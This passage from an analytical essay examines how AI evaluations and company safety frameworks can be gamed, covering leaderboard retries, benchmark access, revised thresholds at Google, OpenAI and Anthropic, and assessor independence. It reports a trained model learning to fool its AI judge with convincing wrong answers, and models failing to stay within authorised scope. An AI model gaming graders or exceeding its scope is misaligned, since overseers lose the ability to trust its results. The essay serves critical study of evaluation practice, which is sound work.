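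The organisers changed the rules in stages. Under the rules that LMArena (2025) published in September, a privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. In April 2026, Arena (2026), as the organisation now calls itself, also required companies that want a score shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. A company can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

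These rules deal fairly well with lucky scores and swapped models. But a company can still test several private variants and withdraw the ones whose results it doesn't like, without the public learning how many it tested. Willison had criticised the organisers' first reply for ignoring this point. He argued that the hidden scores would help people judge how good a company is at building useful models.

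### Who has seen the questions

Private testing also gives companies a supply of realistic test questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data from Chatbot Arena and Google 19.2 percent. They also trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions similar to those on the site, rose from 23.5 percent without Arena data to 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of the mixture. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't carry over directly to its leaderboard. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but not to conclude that access to the questions is useless.

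A company can also have access because it paid for the test. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation, presented FrontierMath, a set of difficult new mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2 percent of them, compared with 2.0 percent for the best earlier model. In a new version of its paper dated the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support but did not say what OpenAI had received in return.

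In January 2025, it became public that OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3's score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems, many without knowing about OpenAI's role. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that its contract had limited what it could disclose, and that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the material was only verbal.

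The reply mentioned a hold-out set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen, which would allow an independent check. *bruce's Shortform* cited a public comment by an Epoch mathematician to point out that this set wasn't finished yet. A few days later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It also had access to the solutions, except for a hold-out set of 50 problems, for which it would get only the questions.

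Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that keeping only the solutions secret was weaker than what Epoch had first described, and he wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Secret solutions prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a company that has the questions can still hire mathematicians to solve them or choose training material on the same topics.

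There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. The released version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that score doesn't prove that OpenAI did so. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better setup, more computing power or a different subset of the problems, and the released model differed from the December one. Because so many conditions changed at once, nobody could tell what part access to the problems had played, if any. A finished hold-out set would have made that much easier to determine.

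### The grader

A score also depends on who or what decides whether an answer is right, harmful or honest. Fixed rules can misjudge answers. Llama 4's scores went up when Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, started accepting "The best answer is A" as a valid format. In October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that an AI model would replace Arena's rules for detecting failed computer commands, because the rules had flagged some correct commands and missed some real errors.

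An AI judge can handle such cases better, but a model can learn to fool it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with a small model from the open Qwen3 family. The model answered grade-school math problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou also checked each final answer against the known solution, but did not use these checks in judging or training.

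After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72 to 94 percent, but true accuracy was 20 percent, about the same as at the start. The model had become better at writing wrong answers that looked right, and the judge now accepted 91 percent of wrong answers, up from 65 percent. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers that were actually correct. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's results did not inflate, so the judge's errors caused the problem rather than the training method.

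The size of the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

so it can't be larger than 1 − accuracy. A judge can overrate a model that is right 20 percent of the time by up to 80 points, but one that is right 90 percent of the time by only 10. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason and was right about 84 percent of the time, the gap was only 9 points. On a test of factual questions, the judge was even slightly too strict.

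The most extreme result therefore applies to tests that a model mostly fails. But when the limit is tight, even a small gap can turn a fail into a pass, as with the grading script that counts partial answers as refusals.

Adding a second judge from another company didn't help much. Zhou had models from the Llama and Gemma families grade the same answers. After training, the Llama judge accepted 57 percent of the wrong answers, up from 48, and the Gemma judge accepted 92 percent, up from 76. Even when a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all had to agree, 55 percent of the wrong answers passed. Training the model to satisfy all three judges didn't solve the problem either.

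When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, it accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, compared with 72 percent when it was told only to recompute the answer and check. The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. It suits mathematics well, but it is harder to apply to whether a reply would help someone make a weapon, because that question has no single answer for the judge to work out. Zhou's models were also much smaller than those that large developers use as graders.

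*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses this experiment to explain why new test questions aren't enough when the grader stays the same. Suppose training has exploited the judge used in development, and the judge now overrates the model by 10 points more than before. If the grader in the final test shares 60 percent of that bias, it will overstate the improvement by 6 points on average, even on questions the model has never seen. Zhou's results suggest that choosing a grader from another company doesn't guarantee that this percentage is low.

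Chen and colleagues found that an AI assistant used in their own research made studies look more rigorous than they were, even though nobody had trained anything to fool it. They used it to classify how AI systems had been tested in 90 studies whose authors described the systems as improving themselves, and in 24 related studies. A person independently classified a random sample of 30. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which classification was whose, and sided with the person 174 times. The AI had recorded that 66 percent of the sampled studies used test tasks that had played no part in choosing the system, but the corrected figure was 41 percent.

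### Banks that estimated their own risk

Banks give an idea of what happens when companies supply the grader and have a financial stake in the result. Under the Basel II rules, which took effect in Europe in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, provided regulators approved the models first. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold against the loan.

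Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied this change in Germany. German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the banks' models with loans from the same period under the older fixed rules. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the models also defaulted more often than loans under the fixed rules, even though banks held less capital against them.

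The 2008 financial crisis fell in this period, and models built in good faith on data from calmer years would have missed it too. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans made under their models. This suggests that they knew these loans were riskier, and used that knowledge to set interest rates but not to calculate their capital requirements.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates of American banks that had lent to the same borrower through a shared loan. Banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates, although a bank's capital should not affect its estimate of a borrower's risk. Across a whole portfolio, the difference in estimated default rates was as large as 1 percentage point, which could raise a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third.

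Neither study shows that anyone falsified a number. A model of default risk involves many judgements about data and methods, and a bank can make each one in its own favor without writing down anything it knows to be false. Developers that build their own graders for refusals or honesty have similar room for judgement, and usually no regulator approves the grader.

### What model reports disclose

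Readers could allow for many of these choices if developers described them. To see how much developers describe, Reed and colleagues compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology. Its criteria cover, among other things, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and how the grader works.

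None of the three reports fully described how the testers elicited the model's abilities, gave an example question from a test, or gave a concrete result that would have proved its conclusion wrong. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19.

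Companies could improve a lot by copying each other. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison. Google DeepMind, for example, gave confidence intervals for its virology results, which the other two did not, but it left out human scores. Reed and colleagues added those scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. But this comparison has a problem with test conditions, because the experts had taken the virology test in its harder format.

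The reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies were not ignoring a known standard, and their newer reports may be better. McCaslin also helped write STREAM. Many of the judgements are subjective, although the researchers usually had two people score each test and let the companies comment. A thin report doesn't prove that the testing was poor, because companies share more details privately with government institutes and may leave things out for security reasons.

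But some of the missing details would be easy and safe to publish. If xAI had stated how many prompts it graded in each language, someone might have noticed much earlier that the refusal scores covered only English.

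## Changing or reinterpreting criteria after results are known

A developer whose model fails a criterion, or seems likely to, can avoid the consequences without changing any test scores. It can rewrite the threshold, interpret an unclear clause in its own favor, or decide that a release isn't a new model and so doesn't need testing.

Late changes to the criterion can weaken a pass as evidence about as much as hidden retries do. In the earlier refusal test with a 5 percent limit, the 3 percent model passed 96 percent of the time and the 6 percent model 34 percent. If the developer finds a reason to revise the criterion after half of all failures, the pass rates rise to 98 and 67 percent, and confidence that a passing model is the 3 percent one falls from 74 to 59 percent. If the developer revised the criterion only when it was wrong, a pass would become stronger evidence. Outsiders have to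 work out which kind of revision the developer made.

### Google's cyber threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", the abilities at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google rewrote several of these levels in September 2025. About two months later, it released Gemini 3 Pro and reported that the model had reached none of them. The table compares versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework, both published in 2025.

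| Ability | Version 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Version 3.0, 22 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with major cyberattacks | Cuts the overall cost at least tenfold, compared with 2024 AI tools | Helps enough for "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with no generative AI |
| Automating cyberattacks | Drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations | No separate level |
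| Helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Gives an actor with few resources a substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough for additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Speeding up AI research | Makes AI progress substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |

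Watchorn and Frederiksen wrote for the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia that Gemini 3 Pro may have reached the old cyber level. They argued that Google had changed both the definition and the test, so a model could drop below the threshold without becoming safer.

They are right about the definition. Version 3.0 drops the tenfold figure and doesn't put a number on "severe". They don't mention that Google also dropped the separate level for automated attacks. But they overlook that version 3.0 compares the new model with no AI instead of with 2024 AI tools, which makes the threshold stricter. Suppose an attack costs $10 million without AI, $6 million with 2024 AI tools and $900,000 with a new model. Compared with the 2024 tools, the cost has fallen less than sevenfold, so the model is below the old threshold. Compared with no AI, it has fallen elevenfold. The new baseline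 therefore counts more of the cost reduction as the model's help, although Google no longer states how much help would cross the threshold.

Whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old level is harder to establish. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. It found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. The score put the model above the alert threshold, which triggers closer analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also passed that threshold, but Google had decided it hadn't reached the critical level. Each challenge tests a single step of an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw, so even a nearly perfect score doesn't show that a whole attack has become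 ten times cheaper.

Google then turned to 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them, and Google cited this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level. Google said it had expected the old challenges to become too easy. That is a good reason to write harder ones, since a test can't measure further progress once a model gets nearly everything right. Google also tried hard to get a solution, allowing between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

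But finishing a complete attack is a different measure from making one cheaper. If a model takes over a share *a* of an attack's cost, and running the model costs almost nothing, the total cost falls by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − a)

A tenfold reduction requires a model to do 90 percent of the work. A model could do that much, need a human for one difficult step in every challenge, and score 0 out of 13. Results on partial progress in the new challenges would be more informative, but Google reported only complete solutions.

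Google had much of the information needed to settle the matter. Its experts had estimated the cost of each phase of more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, and how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. Google said the hacking challenges were meant to estimate the average cost reduction, but it published no such estimate for Gemini 3 Pro. The critics' suspicion is more likely wrong than right, because a model close to the old threshold would probably have completed at least one of the 13 attacks, but Google could have answered it by publishing that estimate.

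Google adopted the new wording because it wanted to assess expected real-world harm more directly, instead of looking mainly at a model's abilities in isolation. The announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), described this as "refining our risk assessment process". The reasoning is sound in principle, because a cheaper attack does little harm if defenders can stop it. But someone has to estimate the harm, and Google called such estimates "highly uncertain" in its analysis of weapons risks.

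### The weapons alert

Critics have a stronger case against the revised weapons threshold than against the cyber one. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google at first couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but later concluded that it hadn't. Gemini 3 Pro then scored significantly higher on a set of biology tests and about the same on virology, but stayed below the alert threshold under the new framework. Google considered this framework better "calibrated to real world harm".

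Comparing Deep Think with the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro isn't entirely fair, because Deep Think is a mode that uses extra computing power for reasoning. But the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro also stayed below the alert threshold, even in Deep Think mode, whereas an older and weaker model had triggered the alert. Google still found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could provide "highly accurate and actionable information" about such weapons.

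Google had evidence for its conclusion. Expert testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time and rarely gave them anything they couldn't find online. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work using either AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the internet alone. Such a trial tests something much closer to real harm than a multiple-choice test does. But Google's report omits the trial's figures and the old and new alert thresholds, so readers can't judge how much of the change came from the evidence.

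The practical effect was probably small, because Google kept its safeguards for both cyber and weapons risks. Version 3.0 was also stricter in some ways, adding a threshold for manipulation and requiring reviews of some models that Google uses only internally. However, Google removed a sentence from version 2.0 about possibly putting "deployment or further development on hold" until it had adequate safeguards. It still promised not to release a model that had reached a critical level until the responsible people inside the company accepted its safety case (a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), but the removed sentence had also covered development.

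### When an upgrade counts as a new model

Version 3.0 required a new risk assessment for later versions of a model with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google's release of an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think on 12 February 2026 tested this rule. The upgrade scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

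In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports the Midas Project's account of an exchange with Google. The watchdog group asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the company added that it had done further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch.

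A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. Gallagher infers that the public had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the model's predecessor.

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), supports part of this account. The new model scored 77.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in its ordinary mode, so most of the jump from 31.1 percent doesn't depend on Deep Think's extra reasoning. In Deep Think mode, its average score on AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times the human reference. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of whether a model can understand and exploit its own situation, which no earlier model had solved consistently. If the upgrade ran on this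 model, it involved a material increase in performance, and the spokesperson's first answer was wrong.

But the card also shows that Google ran a "full evaluation", mostly in Deep Think mode, and found that the model had reached no critical level. The card gives no test dates, so it is unclear whether Google kept its promise. Version 3.0 required an assessment but not its publication, so Google broke its own rule only if it finished the evaluation after 12 February.

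Two months later, Google changed the rule in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. A later version of a model now needs a full assessment only if it has new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, that possibility was the reason given for the rule, and a material increase in performance was enough to require a full assessment. Under the new text, a model could more than double its score on a major benchmark and still not need one.

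Google's decision to skip the full assessment now depends on its belief about what that assessment would find. There is still a decent argument for skipping it. Being better at puzzles doesn't make a model better at helping with weapons, and Google can run lighter versions of its safety tests to check. A company that had to repeat every test after every improvement would also have a reason to make each test shorter.

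Version 3.1 also allows Google to move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if Google judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. For example, if the alert threshold were 6 of 12 challenges and a model solved 7, Google could raise the threshold to 10. A permanent alert isn't very useful, and Google's models had been above the cyber alert threshold since Gemini 2.5 Pro. But if Google moves the threshold whenever a model reaches it, the threshold will track the models' progress instead of the danger.

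Version 3.1 as a whole is harder to call a retreat. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal assessment by a member of the research organisation GovAI, judges it a meaningful improvement. Google added thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and asked for better protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. The assessment criticises how little the framework commits Google to outside review, and notes that this was the only version Google published without a press release. It treats the new re-testing procedure mainly as a clarification, which seems too generous given the second condition.

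### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

The dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 was about what the company's framework already required. OpenAI didn't change the framework when it released the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a level no earlier launch had reached. High means, roughly, that a model can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important software flaws by itself. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

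That was a cautious decision. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short of High because it wasn't consistent enough. On OpenAI's consistency test, it scored 87 percent and the new model scored 90. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck. A company that wanted to avoid the High classification could have argued that the new model was no more dangerous than the old one.

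OpenAI was less cautious about what should follow from the classification. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company's framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, violating its own framework and therefore SB 53.

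OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it has high cyber risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

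OpenAI's version is defensible as a policy, because a model that can hack but loses track of a task after an hour is less likely to escape human control. But even under this reading, OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this, and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

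OpenAI also applied two standards of proof in the same decision. It assumed that the model had the dangerous ability in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked the ability in autonomy because its tests hadn't demonstrated it. If OpenAI had used the cybersecurity standard for autonomy, it might have had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading of the clause.

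The company could have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework before the release, as SB 53 permits. Instead, it published its interpretation together with the results that made the interpretation matter. Courts often read an ambiguous clause in an insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, because the insurer had the chance to make it clear. They could treat a safety framework the same way. California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation, so the dispute hasn't yet settled what the law requires.

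The same safeguards came up again in July 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported experts' claims that OpenAI's rogue models might have taken the company past its own red lines. These claims make the safeguards look more important than they did in February, but they don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex needed them, because later models can have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

### Anthropic's security standard and its promise to pause

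Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. The ASL-3 safeguards include security measures to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Until May 2025, Anthropic promised to guard against theft by most of its own employees, excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May it changed the promise to also exclude everyone who had access, or could request access, to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

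Anthropic presented this as a minor change. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that outsiders did not know how many employees the exclusion covered. If it covered most of the technical staff, the standard had become much weaker, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account.

The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need it. Like OpenAI nine months later, it was cautious in deciding that a model needed more protection but less strict about what that protection had to include.

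Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's promise to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold and the required safeguards weren't ready. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. This is close to Campbell's point about indicators that carry heavy consequences. If admitting that a model is dangerous would force a company to stop while its rivals continue, the people running the test have a strong reason to conclude that the model isn't dangerous.

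Removing the consequence should lead the company to measure more honestly, but it also means the company no longer has to act on a bad result. Anthropic now promises to publish risk reports and, under certain conditions, to have outsiders review them. The reports and reviews can inform the public about a danger, but they can't replace a commitment to stop. A better answer to Karnofsky's problem would be for someone with less at stake to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

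Gallagher also criticises Anthropic for writing a separate document to comply with SB 53 instead of submitting its more detailed policy. This let Anthropic revise its most demanding commitments without changing the legally binding text. OpenAI has since published a separate compliance document too, while Google still has a single framework.

### Exceptions that depend on rivals

Some frameworks state in advance when the company may relax its requirements. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

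Google's equivalent has fewer conditions. Version 2.0 already allowed Google to lower its recommended security level if other widely available models had similar abilities. In version 3.0, Google extended the comparison to the safeguards on the model's use, reasoning that a release adds little risk if similarly capable models are available with few safeguards. Google doesn't promise to announce when it relies on this argument or to remain more careful than the developers of those models.

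A written exception is better than one that a company invents after a bad result, because people can object to it beforehand. The most valuable of OpenAI's conditions is that it publicly announce when it uses the exception. Without that announcement, an outsider who sees a model released with weaker safeguards can't tell whether the company used the exception, reinterpreted its framework or broke it.

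### When companies accept an inconvenient result

Developers sometimes report that a model has crossed a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had become its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. The same month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

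The decision on GPT-6.1 is the stronger evidence, because delaying a flagship model costs a company money. Declaring Astra Critical cost OpenAI less, because the company began releasing the model two days later, although only a small group got its full cyber abilities. A reputation for unmatched hacking skill may also attract some customers. Still, both decisions suggest that developers don't always adjust their criteria until a model passes.

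A company can also have good grounds for abandoning a test. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real software problems and was long the best-known measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful. The company had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Some of the problems had also appeared in models' training data.

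These figures imply that about 82 of the 500 problems were defective, so an honest solver might score no higher than about 84 percent. This fits the scores Google DeepMind listed the same month, in which the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored between 80 and 81 percent. OpenAI's model was slightly behind the other two, so the company had a motive to discredit the test. That motive matters much less because other people can examine the faulty problems. OpenAI also published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, even though its own models had the highest scores on it in Google's comparison.

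OpenAI's changes to its cyber tests are a more ambiguous case. In July 2025, it removed hacking challenges it considered trivial, and over the following months it added more simulated networks. Removing easy problems lowers a model's score, so the changes could have helped keep models below the High capability level, but GPT-5.3-Codex still passed the thresholds.

### What happened when heart researchers had to choose in advance

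Medical trials give a rough idea of how much choices made after results are known can matter. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8 percent) did.

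Researchers in the later trials publicly registered their main outcome before collecting results. Those in the earlier period had more freedom to measure several things, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and present the most favorable one as the main result. Of the 25 later trials, 12 showed a benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the registered one. Without registration, researchers might have reported some of those 12 as successes.

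Registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If a useless treatment has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome, researchers would need about 33 independent outcomes to find a benefit 57 percent of the time. They would need fewer if treatments had real effects on less important outcomes, since a drug can lower blood pressure without preventing any deaths. Ordinary care for heart patients also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit, and earlier researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest effects.

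Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two simpler explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo instead of another treatment hadn't changed, and industry funding made no difference to the chance of a positive result. But because registration began at about the same time for all the trials, comparing results before and after can't separate its effect from the effects of other changes at the time. The study is good evidence that late choices can produce successes, but it can't give a reliable estimate of how many.

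### Telling learning from retreat

Companies should revise their criteria as they learn more, so a revision alone isn't suspicious. Timing is the easiest thing to check. A company that changes a criterion between models, before it has scores for the next one, has less opportunity to fit the criterion to a result. Release dates are only a rough guide to when a company first had scores, because developers test unfinished models for months. Google revised its framework about two months before releasing Gemini 3 Pro and may have had early scores by then. A company could remove this doubt by publishing the date of its first relevant test.

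It also helps to ask who benefits from the change. A company's corrections are more believable if they sometimes make its own models look worse, as xAI's correction of the English-only refusal test did for its newer model, than if they always help the company. A revision with many parts needs checking clause by clause, because stricter security doesn't compensate for a weaker rule on when to test. The benefit can also be hard to see. For example, making a dangerous-capability test harder can look stricter even though it makes the reassuring result more likely.

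Changes to criteria also differ in how easily outsiders can check the evidence for them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified identified defects that others could look for. An explanation such as "better calibrated to real-world harm" may be just as true, but nobody can verify it without the supporting data. Some of that data would help people who want to build weapons, so a company may have to show it to a government or a trusted assessor instead of publishing it.

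The most useful question about a revised criterion is whether the model would have failed the old one. If it would have passed, the revision didn't let a failing model through, whatever the company's motive. A developer can usually find out by applying the old criterion as well, as Google could have done by estimating the cost reduction for Gemini 3 Pro. A company has good reason to publish a favorable answer, so its silence should count somewhat against it, though less when the answer is expensive to produce or would reveal something dangerous.

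## How the assessor's independence affects the verdict

A developer can show an outside assessor evidence that would be dangerous to publish, so an assessor can settle disputes that the public can't. But the assessor may soften its findings to keep what it needs from the developer, such as a contract, a fee or access to the next model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes "a lopsided power dynamic" between AI companies and their outside evaluators, who have no uniform rules to rely on.

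### What an assessor needs from a developer

A developer that chooses its own assessor can choose a lenient one. It doesn't have to ask for leniency, because assessors that report bad results will get less work. Payment adds to the pressure, most obviously if the fee depends on the result. A fixed fee can also influence an assessor that hopes for another contract.

An AI assessor that takes no money from the developer can still depend on the developer for access. Most AI assessors see only what the developer agrees to show them, and the developer can show them less next time, whereas a financial auditor usually has a legal right to see a company's books. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that an evaluator's level of access shapes its entire method.

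A developer may also control publication. If it can block a report, the public sees only the reports the developer likes, much as if the developer had hidden its failed attempts. Even a right to remove trade secrets can become a veto if the developer alone decides what is secret.

Members of the assessor's staff who hope for a job at an AI company also have a reason to be agreeable that doesn't appear in any contract. AI companies want to hire people who know how to test frontier models, and they can pay much more than a non-profit can.

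Finally, the developer may have written the criterion that the assessor applies. This is a problem even when the assessor faces none of the other pressures.

### How an honest audit can approve a weak standard

An auditor that the developer can't influence could check every answer in the earlier refusal test and confirm that the model met the looser limit of 8 percent harmful answers. The certificate would be accurate, but a pass under that limit barely distinguishes a model that gives 3 percent harmful answers from one that gives 6 percent. The audit rules out a false report, but it can't make the result more informative than the criterion allows.

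Developers see confirming claims as one of the main uses of outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, writes that third parties can confirm a company's evaluations or claims, and can also bring independent methods and extra expertise. Confirmation is useful when the claim is demanding, but readers may mistake it for a verdict on the model's safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

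Accountants have a partial answer in ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of things other than financial accounts. BABL AI, which sells audits, recommends the standard for AI in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*. The standard distinguishes the party responsible for the thing being audited, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the audit and the auditor who gives the opinion. It also requires the auditor to decide whether the criteria are suitable before taking the job. An auditor who followed it could refuse to certify that a model's risk is "acceptable" when nobody has defined the word. But a developer can fill the first three roles at once, and an auditor who rejects its criteria will probably lose the contract.

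### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

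Factories, auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories, most of them textile plants, and randomly assigned about half to the new arrangement for two years. The rest kept the normal system.

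In the treatment group, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to those of the colleges got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

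The colleges also visited a sample of control factories, which were audited under the normal system. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 percent of control factories were within the limit and that 73 percent were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

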